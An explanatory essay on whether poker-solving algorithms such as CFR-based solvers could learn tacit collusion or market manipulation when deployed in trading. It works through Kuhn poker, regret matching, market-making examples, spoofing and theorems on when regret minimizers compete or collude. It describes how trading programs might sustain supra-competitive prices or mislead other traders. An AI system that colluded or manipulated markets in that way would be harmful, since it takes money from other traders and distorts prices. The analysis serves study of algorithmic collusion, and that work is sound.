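# Can poker-solving algorithms used in financial markets learn tacit collusion or manipulation?

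## How poker solvers work, and what collusion and manipulation mean in a market

Poker solvers are programs that calculate poker strategies, mostly by playing huge numbers of hands against themselves. Since late 2016, the best have beaten professionals even at poker with no limit on bet size, and some solver developers have moved into finance. Three developers of one such program, DeepStack, left to found EquiLibre Technologies, which set out to trade stocks and cryptocurrency, according to The Next Web's *The team that built an AI to dominate poker* (2022).

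Suppose several firms each run a program of this kind, instructed only to make money. Could the programs learn to compete less aggressively with each other, so that all of them earn more at the expense of other traders? Could one of them learn to mislead other traders about what a stock is worth? Nobody outside the firms has published a test of a deployed system, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence from game theory, simulations, real market data and past enforcement cases. Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the highest value. Poker solvers work differently, so findings about Q-learning may not hold for them.

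### Poker with three cards

Real poker is too big to work through by hand. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) describes a version that is small enough. The deck has only a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player may check, which means betting nothing, or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the chip. After a check, the second player may also check or may bet one chip, in which case the first player must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

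This is an imperfect-information game, meaning the players do not see everything relevant. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet knows that the opponent has either the king or the jack, but not which. Game theorists put those two situations into one information set, a group of positions that look identical to the player who has to act. A strategy assigns a probability to each available action at every information set, such as calling one time in three when holding the queen and facing a bet.

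A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. What an equilibrium guarantees depends on the type of game. Two-player poker is zero-sum, since whatever one player wins the other loses. As Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players alternate seats. Kuhn's game needs the alternation because the first player loses an average of an eighteenth of a chip per hand at equilibrium. In a general-sum game, the players can gain or lose together. Two shops on the same street, for example, both lose from a price war and both gain from high prices, at their customers' expense.

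### Why equilibrium play includes bluffing

Suppose the first player checks with the queen. The second player holds the king or the jack, and should always bet the king. If the second player never bet the jack, every bet would mean a king, so the first player would always fold the queen, and the king would win only the chip the first player had already put in the pot. Brown and Sandholm describe the same problem in full-sized poker, where opponents learn to fold against anyone who bets only with the best possible hand.

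Betting every jack is a mistake too. An opponent holding the queen would then always call, because calling would win two chips from a jack as often as it lost two to a king, while folding always loses one. The second player should instead bluff at a frequency *b* that makes calling and folding equally good for that opponent. If the second player always bets a king and bets a jack with probability *b*, a bet comes from a jack with probability *b*/(1 + *b*). Calling with the queen therefore earns (2*b* − 2)/(1 + *b*) chips on average, and folding earns −1. The two are equal when *b* is one third, which is the second player's equilibrium frequency for betting a jack after a check.

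Bluffs earn nothing extra by themselves. At equilibrium, the opponent calls the first player's opening bet with every king and a third of queens, so betting a jack loses one chip on average, the same as checking it. Bluffing instead makes bets with a king more profitable, because an opponent who knows the bettor might hold a jack will sometimes call with a queen.

Kuhn wrote that people generally thought bluffing was a matter of psychology and beyond the reach of mathematics, but in his small game the bluffing frequency can be calculated from the payoffs. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, call bluffing a necessary feature of any competitive poker strategy. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, quote John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, who said, "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception." The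 first lesson for markets is that a program can end up misleading its opponents because doing so at the right rate is part of the most profitable strategy, even if nobody asked it to and nothing in its code refers to deception.

### Regret matching

Solvers find these frequencies by keeping track of regret, which is a number and has nothing to do with feelings. It measures how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed alternative than with what it did. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) gives the formal definition. After *T* rounds, player *i* has regret

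$$R_i^T=\max_{\sigma_i'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}^t)-u_i(\sigma^t)\Big)$$

where $\sigma^t$ stands for the strategies that everyone used in round *t*, $\sigma_{-i}^t$ for those of the other players, $\sigma_i'$ for the fixed alternative, and $u_i$ for player *i*'s payoff.

Regret matching turns such numbers into behaviour. The player keeps a running total of regret for each action, ignores the actions whose total is negative, and picks among the rest with probabilities proportional to their totals:

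$$\sigma^{t+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R^t(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R^t(b),0)}$$

If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) works this through for rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the first round the player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have scored one point more and scissors two points more, so the total regrets for rock, paper and scissors are now 0, 1 and 2. The player chooses each move with probability proportional to its total regret, so the probabilities for the next round are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the player then chooses scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have scored one point more and paper two, which brings the totals to 1, 3 and 2 and the probabilities to 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. In the third round the player wins with rock against scissors. Paper would have scored two points less and scissors one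 point less, so all three totals are now 1 and the player is back to choosing each move with probability 1/3, which happens to be the equilibrium. Three rounds don't prove that the rule works in general, but Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that under it total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

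Applying regret matching directly to poker would require a running total for every complete strategy. Even in Kuhn's game, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, which makes 64 complete strategies without any randomizing, and the number doubles with each additional two-way decision. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* with an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which keeps separate totals at each information set. They proved that reducing all these local regrets reduces the regret of the whole strategy. Most poker solvers derive from CFR.

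CFR starts from the game tree, a map of everything that can happen. Kuhn's game has six possible deals, each with five possible betting sequences, and each of the 30 endings has a payoff. The program groups the decision points into twelve information sets and begins by playing at random in all of them. It then plays against itself over many rounds, and in each round it works out what every action at every information set would have been worth.

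It calls this quantity the counterfactual value, and *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) writes it as

$$v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\sum_{z}\pi(h\cdot a,z)\,u_i(z)$$

Here *I* is the information set, and *h* runs over the positions that the player cannot tell apart. The factor $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to *h*, leaving out the player's own choices. The last part adds up the payoffs at every ending *z* that the hand could reach after action *a*, weighted by their probabilities. The value is "counterfactual" because it assumes that the player was trying to reach this point, even if its current strategy never does. Without that assumption, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the program would stop learning about situations that its own strategy rarely reaches. The regret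 for an action in that round is its counterfactual value minus the value of the mixture of actions that the program played.

Something like bluffing appears within two rounds of this, as the first player's opening decision with the jack shows. In round one, everybody plays at random. A bet wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls, so it averages −0.5. A check averages −1.25, because the jack loses every showdown and a random player sometimes puts in another chip to call a bet. Two of the six equally likely deals give the first player the jack, so both averages are multiplied by one third, which gives counterfactual values of −1/6 for betting and −5/12 for checking. The random mixture is worth −7/24, so betting has a regret of +1/8 and checking −1/8. In round two, the program therefore bets every jack.

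The copy in the other seat has also been updating, and it has learned to call with the queen because random opponents bet jacks as often as kings. In round two every bluff with the jack is therefore called and loses two chips, where a check would have lost one. The total for checking rises by 1/3 to 5/24, while the total for betting stays at 3/24. In round three the program bets its jacks with probability 3/8, just above the equilibrium range for the first player, which runs from zero to one third.

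The strategies keep swinging like this as each copy adjusts to what the other did last. The average over all rounds, rather than the last strategy, is the one expected to be good. This average weights each round by how likely the player's own strategy was to reach the decision in question. For the jack, the average after three rounds is still far off at 0.625, and real programs need far more rounds. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) reports that top poker programs usually use between 100 and 1,000.

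In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium as their regret per round shrinks. Suppose that after many rounds neither player's regret per round exceeds some small number ε. When the two regrets are added, the payoffs the players actually received cancel, because they are equal and opposite. This leaves the amount the best possible reply would win against player two's average strategy, plus the equivalent amount against player one's, and this sum is at most 2ε. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by abandoning the average strategies, so they are close to a Nash equilibrium. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) states that the bound on regret per round falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, although in practice CFR converges much faster. The proof depends on the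 payoffs cancelling, which they do not do in a general-sum game.

A refined version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after every round and gives later rounds more weight in the average. In January 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used it to almost solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, would lose less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand to a perfect opponent.

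### From DeepStack to Student of Games

Fixed bet sizes keep the game to around 10^13 decision points. The no-limit version, where players may bet any amount they have, has more than 10^160, too many for any computer to go through even once. Earlier programs solved a simplified version of the game and matched real bets to the bets in that version, and professionals beat them.

Chess programs handle the size of the game by searching ahead from the current position and ignoring what might have happened instead. This fails when information is hidden, as Brown and Sandholm (2017), *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show with a coin game. One player sees how the coin lands and can either sell it, which brings in 50 cents for heads and costs 50 cents for tails, or keep it and let an opponent guess. The opponent wins a dollar from the first player for a correct guess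 and loses a dollar for a wrong one. The opponent's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which holds the first player to an average of zero. Always guessing heads would let the first player win an average of 75 cents a game, and always guessing tails 25 cents. If the two sale prices are swapped, the opponent should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing part of the game is unchanged, because the best guess depends on what the first player could have got by selling.

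DeepStack was the first program to search soundly under these conditions. Before every action, it re-solved the next part of the game, using a record of how likely it was to hold each possible hand and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. A neural network trained on millions of random poker situations estimated the values beyond that part. In November and December 2016, 33 professionals played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Moravčík and colleagues say professionals consider 50 a sizable margin.

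In January 2017 Libratus, built by Brown and Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists over 120,000 hands. It computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, solved the later betting rounds in detail during play, and repaired gaps that its opponents' bets had revealed. Their Pluribus (July 2019) played six-player poker, using a basic strategy that took eight days to compute and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. ReBeL, published by Facebook's AI laboratory in 2020, combined search with self-play during training, so that its value estimates came from situations that arise in play, and it needed much less built-in knowledge of poker. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) presented a single algorithm, again built on CFR, for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard.

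In some of the Pluribus experiments, one professional played against five copies of the program, which gave the copies an obvious opportunity to collude. Brown and Sandholm argue that the copies "could not intentionally collude", because Pluribus had no information about who its opponents were and did not adjust its strategy to them. It responds to every bet within a hand but carries nothing over to the next. That is reassuring about Pluribus, but a trading firm has every reason to retrain its program on the previous day's events, which would give the program the memory that Pluribus lacked.

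### Order books and the people who use them

Most modern exchanges run on a limit order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders sorted by price. A trader can add a limit order to the list at a chosen price and wait, or trade immediately at the best price already there. The spread is the gap between the highest buy price (the bid) and the lowest sell price (the ask).

Market makers post orders to buy at the bid and sell at the ask, and earn the spread between the two prices. Some of the people they trade with are informed traders, who know something about what the asset is worth. Others are what economists call noise traders, whose orders carry no information about value, such as a pension fund that needs cash. The market maker cannot see which kind of trader sent an order, so it has to judge from the orders what an informed trader might know, much as a poker player judges from the bets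 what cards an opponent might hold.

In a small example of how that judgment sets prices, a share will turn out to be worth either 110 or 90 dollars, with equal probability. One trader in five knows which, and the other four, called noise traders, buy or sell at random. If the share is worth 110, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.6 (0.2 from the informed trader plus 0.4 from the noise traders). If it is worth 90, the probability is 0.4. So when somebody buys, the chance that the share is worth 110 rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and its expected value rises from 100 to 102. A market maker who sold for less than 102 would lose money on average, and a rival could undercut one who asked for more. Competition therefore pushes the ask to 102 and, by the same reasoning, the bid to 98. At those prices, market makers' losses to informed traders equal their gains from noise traders on average.

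### High profits and collusion

Now suppose two market makers share this business and both ask 103. Each sale brings in one dollar more than the share is worth on average, so if they split the customers evenly, each earns 50 cents per order. Their profit is supra-competitive, which means that it is above the level of the one-shot competitive equilibrium, whatever the cause.

Either firm could break this outcome by asking 102.90, which would win every customer and earn 90 cents per order. One possible deterrent is for each firm to follow a rule: ask 103 as long as the other does, and drop to 102 for good as soon as the other undercuts. Undercutting then gains 40 cents once but loses 50 cents in every later round, so restraint is more profitable for any firm that values a dollar in the next round at more than about 44 cents today. This is tacit collusion, in which firms earn more than competition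 allows by coordinating restraint without any agreement or communication. They don't need to see each other's orders, which many exchanges keep anonymous. They can use a price-trigger strategy, holding back in normal times and turning aggressive when the observed price suggests that a rival has deviated.

The programs can also arrive at 103 without such a rule. Both may have settled on that price early and not tried 102.90 often enough to learn what it would earn, which can happen with Q-learning. Or both may overestimate how many of their customers are informed, and charge for a risk that isn't there. An observer who saw only prices and profits could not tell these cases from collusion, but the programs behave differently when somebody undercuts them. Colluding programs start a price war and, under most such strategies, later return to the high price. Programs that merely learned badly don't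 punish the undercutting, and a better-trained newcomer can take their customers. Better learning should correct their mistakes, but it could make collusion worse.

None of this could happen in two-player poker, where the players can only take money from each other. Two market makers can both do better at the same time by taking money from noise traders, so the game between them is general-sum.

### Manipulation

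Market manipulation means trading or placing orders to create a false price or a false impression of supply or demand. One trader can do this alone, whereas collusion requires at least two parties who hold back from competing with each other. A manipulator might buy heavily to drive a price up, wait for others to take the rise as a sign of good news, and then sell to them. Spoofing is a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they execute. For example, a trader who wants to sell 300 shares at a good price could post orders to buy 5,000 just below the current bid. Other traders read this as strong demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer then sells them the 300 shares and cancels the orders to buy 5,000.

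Hiding information is different from posting deceptive orders. An informed trader who splits a large purchase into many small ones hides what they know, as any competent poker player would, but wants every order to execute. Market makers expect this, and the spread in the example above already compensates them for it.

Spoofing is closer to bluffing. Both mislead others about what someone privately knows or wants, and both are profitable only among enough honest bets or orders, because people who expected only bluffs would stop reacting. A poker player who bluffs has already put chips in the pot and can be called, whereas a spoofer plans to cancel the order before anyone can trade against it and is at risk only if the market moves too fast.

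## Theory: do the guarantees of poker solvers hold in markets?

CFR is guaranteed to find a near-equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. Markets are general-sum, so the guarantee does not apply to them. A solver might still compete rather than collude, depending on the kind of market and on whether its developers model each round of trading as a separate game.

### Why the proof fails when players can gain together

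In the zero-sum proof, the payoffs that the two players received cancel when their regrets are added. In a general-sum game they leave a remainder. Suppose that neither player has more than ε of regret per round. Let $\bar u_1$ and $\bar u_2$ be the payoffs they received per round, let $\bar\sigma$ stand for their average strategies, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be what each could gain by abandoning the average strategy while the other keeps to it. Adding the two regrets, and subtracting what the average strategies earn against each other, gives

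$$g_1+g_2\le 2\varepsilon+\big[(\bar u_1+\bar u_2)-(u_1(\bar\sigma)+u_2(\bar\sigma))\big]$$

In a zero-sum game, both sums inside the square brackets are zero, which leaves the usual bound of 2ε. In a general-sum game, the brackets contain the difference between the players' combined earnings in actual play and what they would earn if each drew actions independently from the same averages. This difference measures what the players gain from the timing of their actions relative to each other. For example, two sellers earn more if they raise their prices in the same rounds than if they raise them just as often but at unrelated times. Low regret alone does not rule this out.

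In *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Richard Gibson bounds how much the equilibrium guarantee weakens when a game is not zero-sum. If the two players' payoffs always sum to within δ of zero, neither player can gain more than 2(ε + δ) by deviating from the average strategies. The bound is tight enough to be useful when a game is almost zero-sum, such as poker with a small bonus for aggressive play.

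Average strategies can perform badly in other games. Suppose action A earns 2 against *a* and nothing against *b*, action B earns 2 against *b* and nothing against *a*, and action C earns 1.5 against either. If play alternates between (A, *a*) and (B, *b*), the player choosing among A, B and C earns 2 every round. No fixed action would have done better, so the player has no regret. The average strategy chooses A or B at random with equal probability, without matching them to the opponent's moves. It therefore earns only 1 on average against either *a* or *b*, less than the 1.5 from C. This matters for CFR because most solvers deploy the average strategy.

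In any game, if every player has low regret, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The definition uses an imaginary mediator who draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player which one to take. The distribution of these draws is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. The players don't need a real mediator, because their shared history can coordinate their actions.

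The condition is weak. In one of Gibson's examples, a player has no regret despite choosing, in a quarter of all rounds, an action that is worse than another one whatever the opponent does. This is because the player averages 1.25 per round, while no fixed action would have averaged more than 1.

CFR can still do well in games where no theorem guarantees that it will reach an equilibrium. For example, Gibson's CFR-based program won the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

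### Two traders with the same information

A small trading game shows what the loss of the guarantee means. Two traders both know that a share is worth one dollar more than everyone else expects. Each buys some quantity, and the price rises by the total they buy, with quantities measured so that one unit moves the price by one dollar. If they buy $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first trader earns

$$x_1(1-x_1-x_2)$$

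and the second earns the same with the roles swapped. The best reply to a rival who buys $x_2$ is to buy $(1-x_2)/2$. Both traders are making best replies only when each buys 1/3, which leaves a margin of 1/3 and a profit of 1/9 each.

They could do better by holding back. A cartel would choose the total that maximizes combined profit, which is 1/2, so each would buy 1/4 and earn 1/8. The traders' combined profit rises from 2/9 to 1/4, or by an eighth. Their counterparties pay for it. The market makers who sold the shares lose more to informed traders, and have to recover the loss from noise traders through a wider spread. The price also becomes less informative, since it moves by half of the good news instead of two thirds. (The example keeps the price response fixed. Market makers who noticed the smaller orders would adjust it, which would change the size of these numbers.)

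Each member of the cartel has an incentive to cheat. The best reply to 1/4 is 3/8, which earns 9/64 instead of the 8/64 from staying at 1/4.

Gibson's bound is uninformative here. If neither trader buys more than 1/2, their combined profit lies between 0 and 1/4. Subtracting a constant from the payoffs doesn't change anyone's decisions, and the best choice of constant reduces δ to 1/8. By the bound, a trader could then gain at most 1/4, plus a small term for ε, by switching strategies. But no trader can make more than 1/4 in this game, so this would be true of any strategies.

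A direct calculation does much better. Let *M* be the average total that the two traders buy per round. Their combined profit in a round with total *Q* is *Q*(1 − *Q*), and since this curve bends downwards, its average cannot exceed *M*(1 − *M*). A trader without regret must earn at least what the best fixed quantity would have earned against the rival's average. Adding that requirement for both traders gives

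$$M(1-M)\ \ge\ \frac{(2-M)^2}{8}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (3M-2)^2\le 0$$

The only solution is *M* = 2/3, the competitive total. If each trader has regret of up to ε per round, the total differs from 2/3 by at most (4/3)√ε. To average the cartel's total of 1/2, each trader would need regret of at least 1/64 per round, which is the amount a cartel member gives up by not cheating. So if each round stands alone and both traders use programs that drive their regret to zero, such as CFR, they must compete in this game.

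### High prices that leave no regret

Market makers compete by quoting prices, and in price competition the coarse correlated equilibria can be much worse. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) computes examples for two sellers who each choose among nine prices. When a small price difference moves only some of the customers, it finds no coarse correlated equilibria far from the competitive price. When the cheaper seller gets every customer, it finds some that include high prices no rational seller would choose. An exchange that sends each order to the best quote is more like this second case.

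Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, simulated two standard regret-minimizing algorithms in a pricing game that economists often use to study Q-learning. One algorithm, Multiplicative Weights, raises the probability of actions that would have paid well. The other, Follow the Perturbed Leader, adds random noise to each action's past record and picks the action with the best result. Each seller chose among 15 prices over a million rounds. Prices settled at the competitive level, while Q-learning programs in the same game usually ended up with prices well above it.

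Nisan and Zerah proved that minimizing regret does not prevent collusion. Their counterexample has two sellers with no costs and customers who always buy from one of them. A seller who charges *p* when the rival charges *q* gets a share 1/(1 + e^(*p*−*q*)) of the customers. The competitive price is 2, at which each seller earns 1 per round. If both sellers instead charge 3 in seven rounds out of eight and both charge 21 in the remaining one, each earns an average of 2.63 per round.

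This pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium because any fixed price would earn a seller less than the pattern's average of 2.63. A price just under 3 attracts more customers in the ordinary rounds but gives up the huge profit in the expensive ones. A price of about 18 takes nearly all the customers in the expensive rounds but almost none in the others, so it averages 2.14. The same construction works for any target price above 2.

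The example assumes that customers always buy, which is why a price of 21 can be profitable. It is also an existence proof. For every coarse correlated equilibrium, there are regret-minimizing programs that reach it, but someone may have to design them to do so, for instance by making them follow a shared script and return to ordinary learning if the other side deviates. The familiar algorithms in the simulations did not behave this way.

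The averaging step in poker solvers also removes any pattern that depends on timing, unless the programs share a signal that identifies the round. If two firms ran the average strategies from this pattern on separate computers, each would charge 3 with probability 7/8 and 21 with probability 1/8, but they would no longer coordinate when they charged each price. Profit would fall from 2.63 to about 1.64 each, and either firm could then raise its own profit to 2.14 by charging about 18.

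### Learners that abandon bad prices

Internal regret, a finer measure, detects this pattern. It takes the rounds in which a player chose a certain action and measures how much more the player would have earned by replacing it with another. In each round where a seller charged 21, it earned 10.5 but would have earned about 17 by charging 18. Ordinary regret, also called external regret, misses this because it only compares the seller's earnings with those from charging the same price in every round.

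Nisan and Zerah found that a weaker requirement, based on strict domination, is enough to rule such patterns out. An action is strictly dominated if another action earns more whatever the rivals do. Once the players drop their dominated actions, others may become dominated, and the elimination continues.

The two-trader game shows how far this can go:

- Buying more than 1/2 is never sensible, because 1/2 is the best reply even to a rival who buys nothing.
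- If the rival buys at most 1/2, then buying less than 1/4 is always worse than buying 1/4.
- If the rival buys at least 1/4, then buying more than 3/8 is always worse than buying 3/8.
- If the rival buys at most 3/8, then buying less than 5/16 is always worse than buying 5/16.

The fourth step removes the cartel's quantity of 1/4, and further steps close in on 1/3.

Real programs learn from experience instead of reasoning this way, so Nisan and Zerah define domination by past results. An action counts as dominated up to now if another action would have beaten it in all but a small fraction of past rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if it almost never uses such actions in the long run. They prove that when every player in a finite game learns this way, the share of rounds in which anyone uses an action that repeated elimination would remove falls to zero. The proof follows the elimination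 step by step. Players first abandon the actions that are bad whatever the other players do. Actions that were good only against those then build up a bad record, so the players abandon them too.

In the pricing game with a fixed list of prices, eliminating dominated prices leaves only those within two steps of the competitive price, so domination-avoiding sellers end up competing. This wide class of algorithms includes Multiplicative Weights, every algorithm that minimizes internal regret, and every mean-based algorithm, which is one that rarely picks an action whose average past payoff is clearly lower than another's.

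Bichler and colleagues reached a similar result for mean-based algorithms under three models of customer demand. They also tested algorithms that their proof does not cover, giving each seller 21 prices to choose from and 250,000 rounds. In their main comparison, only UCB kept prices high, and only against copies of itself. UCB favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. In earlier work they cite, identical copies of UCB explored the same prices at the same times, so neither learned what it would earn by undercutting the other. Prices fell when one seller used a different algorithm, and UCB's effect on prices was much smaller with more than three sellers.

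Two copies of CFR in self-play are also identical, but CFR calculates what every alternative price would have earned in every round, whereas UCB learns only about the price it charged. CFR therefore accounts for the profit from undercutting even if it has never undercut.

CFR is not on Nisan and Zerah's list of domination-avoiding algorithms, but Gibson had supplied the missing piece in 2013. A strictly dominated action falls behind the alternative by at least some fixed amount every round. The highest regret total grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, so the total for the dominated action eventually turns negative, and regret matching then gives it probability zero. The same happens to actions that become dominated later. (One technicality is that a player whose totals are all zero or below must choose among the actions with the highest total, and not at random among all of them.)

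CFR cannot collude in a one-round pricing game. When there is only one decision to make, CFR is regret matching, and Gibson's theorem shows that regret matching discards whatever elimination removes. Nisan and Zerah's analysis of the market shows that elimination removes everything except nearly competitive prices. Private information should not change the part of this argument about CFR. In a one-round game, only chance determines which forecast a trader sees, so the program keeps returning to each situation and learning about it.

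### When only one side learns this way

These results assume that every seller uses the right type of learning algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay well above the competitive level when one seller does not. In its model, two sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1, and competition would push the price close to 0. The first seller commits to a regret-minimizing algorithm, and the second then looks for the most profitable strategy against it. Both earn a sizeable fraction of the monopoly profit, even if the second seller only draws prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to the first seller's prices.

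A short calculation shows how this is possible when the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Suppose the second seller randomizes its price so that it is above *p* with probability 1/(e*p*), for every *p* between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale with that probability and earns *p* × 1/(e*p*) = 1/e on average. The learner earns the same at every price in the range, so a tiny adjustment to the distribution is enough to make it settle just below 1. The second seller then undercuts the learner in about 63% of rounds and also earns 1/e on average. Customers pay 2/e on average, or about 0.74, which matches the numerical result reported by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues.

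This arrangement involves no threat. The second seller charges high prices often enough that the learner would not earn more by competing for every customer. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if the first seller's algorithm minimizes internal regret, some fixed distribution of prices for the second seller makes the pair an equilibrium, so neither firm would want to replace its program.

This matters for trading because a solver computes replies to whichever rivals its developers model. In ordinary self-play, the rival is another copy of the solver. But a firm that modelled its competitors as regret minimizers, perhaps after studying their quotes, could find the profitable distribution without trying to collude.

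Regret minimizers can also break up a cartel. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) starts with *N* sellers whose strategies form an equilibrium of a repeated game, possibly at the highest price. A seller whose profit is no higher than the median then switches to minimizing regret. The paper describes this as a person taking over from a program, but the mathematics is the same for a firm that installs a simple learning algorithm. The average price falls to at most (ln *N* + 1)/*N* of the maximum, which is about a third with ten sellers and 6% with a hundred. With only two sellers the limit is 85%, so the result offers little protection in a market that two firms dominate. The price can also stay high if the remaining strategies take account of who has switched.

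### Past prices in the game

The theorems that favour CFR treat every round as a new game, although trading firms meet the same rivals thousands of times a day. In the two-trader game, suppose each trader buys 1/4 for as long as the other does, and goes back to 1/3 for good after any deviation. Let *d* be the discount factor, which is what a dollar in the next round is worth today. Restraint pays if the cartel profit is at least as good as one round of cheating followed by competition:

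$$\frac18\ \ge\ (1-d)\,\frac{9}{64}+d\,\frac19\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d\ge\frac{9}{17}$$

A trader who values a dollar in the next round at more than about 53 cents today (a discount factor above about 0.53) therefore has no reason to cheat. When rounds are seconds apart, the discount factor is close to 1, so this condition holds. Collusion is harder in real markets because noise orders also move the price, which makes a deviation difficult to recognize. Price-trigger strategies are one way to address this problem.

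Developers can give a program past prices in two ways, with opposite results. The simple way is to keep separate regret totals for each recent price and judge every action by its immediate profit. Nisan and Zerah proved that a domination-avoiding learner remains so with this kind of memory, so it competes, and memory alone does not help it collude.

The other way is to include later rounds in the game itself, so that the value of an action includes everything that follows from it, such as the rival's reaction to being undercut. Nisan and Zerah identify this foresight as the reason their theorem does not cover Q-learning, since a domination-avoiding learner cannot accept a loss now for a larger gain later. CFR on a game tree with many rounds has the same foresight, because its counterfactual values run to the end of the tree. CFR must compete when the tree covers one round, but over many rounds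 the cartel strategies can form an equilibrium, and elimination never removes an equilibrium strategy.

*Regret* also means something different in the larger tree. In a one-round game, it measures how much more a lower price would have earned if the rival's price had stayed the same. In the tree, the calculation holds the rival's whole strategy fixed, including any punishment. For this reason, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) treats learners that minimize policy regret, a measure that allows for rivals' reactions, as a problem for algorithmic pricing.

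A game tree must end, and a known last round works against collusion. Nobody can be punished after that round, so only the competitive quantity survives elimination. Players in the round before then have no future collusion to protect, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gibson proved that CFR also removes actions ruled out by this step-by-step elimination, provided the opponents keep reaching the relevant situations often enough. Counterfactual values depend on how likely the opponent is to reach a situation, so the program stops learning about situations the opponent never reaches and may keep a bad action there indefinitely.

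Traders plan punishments for situations that their opponents avoid. Suppose the two-trader game lasts two rounds, without discounting. Both traders plan to buy 1/4 in the first round and 1/3 in the second, but if one cheats by buying a different amount in the first round, the other buys 1/2 in the second. Keeping to the plan earns each trader 1/8 + 1/9, or about 0.236. Cheating earns at most 9/64 in the first round and 1/16 in the second, or about 0.203 in total. Neither trader gains by cheating, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The threat to buy 1/2 is irrational, because the punisher would earn more by buying 3/8 if the cheater cuts back to 1/4. But neither trader cheats, so CFR gives the situation after cheating zero weight and would never correct the threat.

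CFR might not arrive at such a point, because it normally starts from random play, which reaches every situation, so the last-round decisions get some training before the sellers have learned restraint. Those decisions should move towards 1/3, and without a threat the earlier rounds should follow. This is a tendency, not a theorem, and the argument is more convincing for small trees than for large ones. With 15 prices and two sellers, ten rounds can unfold in more than 10^23 ways. No program can train on them all, so developers would have to group histories or use a neural network to estimate values for histories outside its training data. The condition in Gibson's theorem would then be hard to check.

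Approximation also weakens the argument from the last round. If a cartel punishes cheating with permanent competition, a member of a 100-round cartel does best by waiting until the final round to cheat, which gains it 1/64 once. That averages 1/6400 per round, or about an eighth of a percent of the cartel profit. A solver that stops once no player can gain more than that has not ruled out the cartel. Collina and colleagues use the same allowance and find that equilibria in their pricing model can then support any price from the lowest to the highest.

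Developers may also prefer a game tree without a definite last round. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), for example, models repeated pricing as a game that ends at a time the players don't know. If a DeepStack-style solver had learned its estimates of later play from restrained trading, those estimates would make undercutting look costly, much as the prospect of real future rounds would.

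Even a solver that found a collusive equilibrium would need a compatible rival to sustain it. In a two-player zero-sum game, two players can compute different equilibria separately and each still gets the value of the game. Gibson points out that this fails in general-sum games. A program trained to buy 1/4 and punish deviations could meet one trained to buy 1/3, treat this as a deviation, and compete from the second round onwards. Two firms that train their programs separately could still collude, but they would need similar software, similar models of the market, or time to adapt to each other.

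### Solvers told to collude

Researchers have shown that programs can compute collusive strategies very well when instructed to. *Ex ante coordination in team games* (2018), by Farina, Celli and colleagues, including Libratus co-developer Tuomas Sandholm, studied poker games in which two players secretly work together against a third. The partners agree on tactics beforehand and share their winnings, but can communicate during play only through bets that everyone can see.

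Agreeing beforehand is valuable because it lets the partners randomize together. In one of the paper's examples, an opponent secretly picks left or right, and the team wins 2 if both partners match that choice. If the partners toss separate coins, they both match it a quarter of the time and average 0.5. If they toss one coin before the game and both follow it, they match it half the time and average 1. Even an opponent who knows the plan cannot prevent this without seeing the coin. The partners can also agree that certain bets will stand for certain cards, which lets them signal privately through ordinary play.

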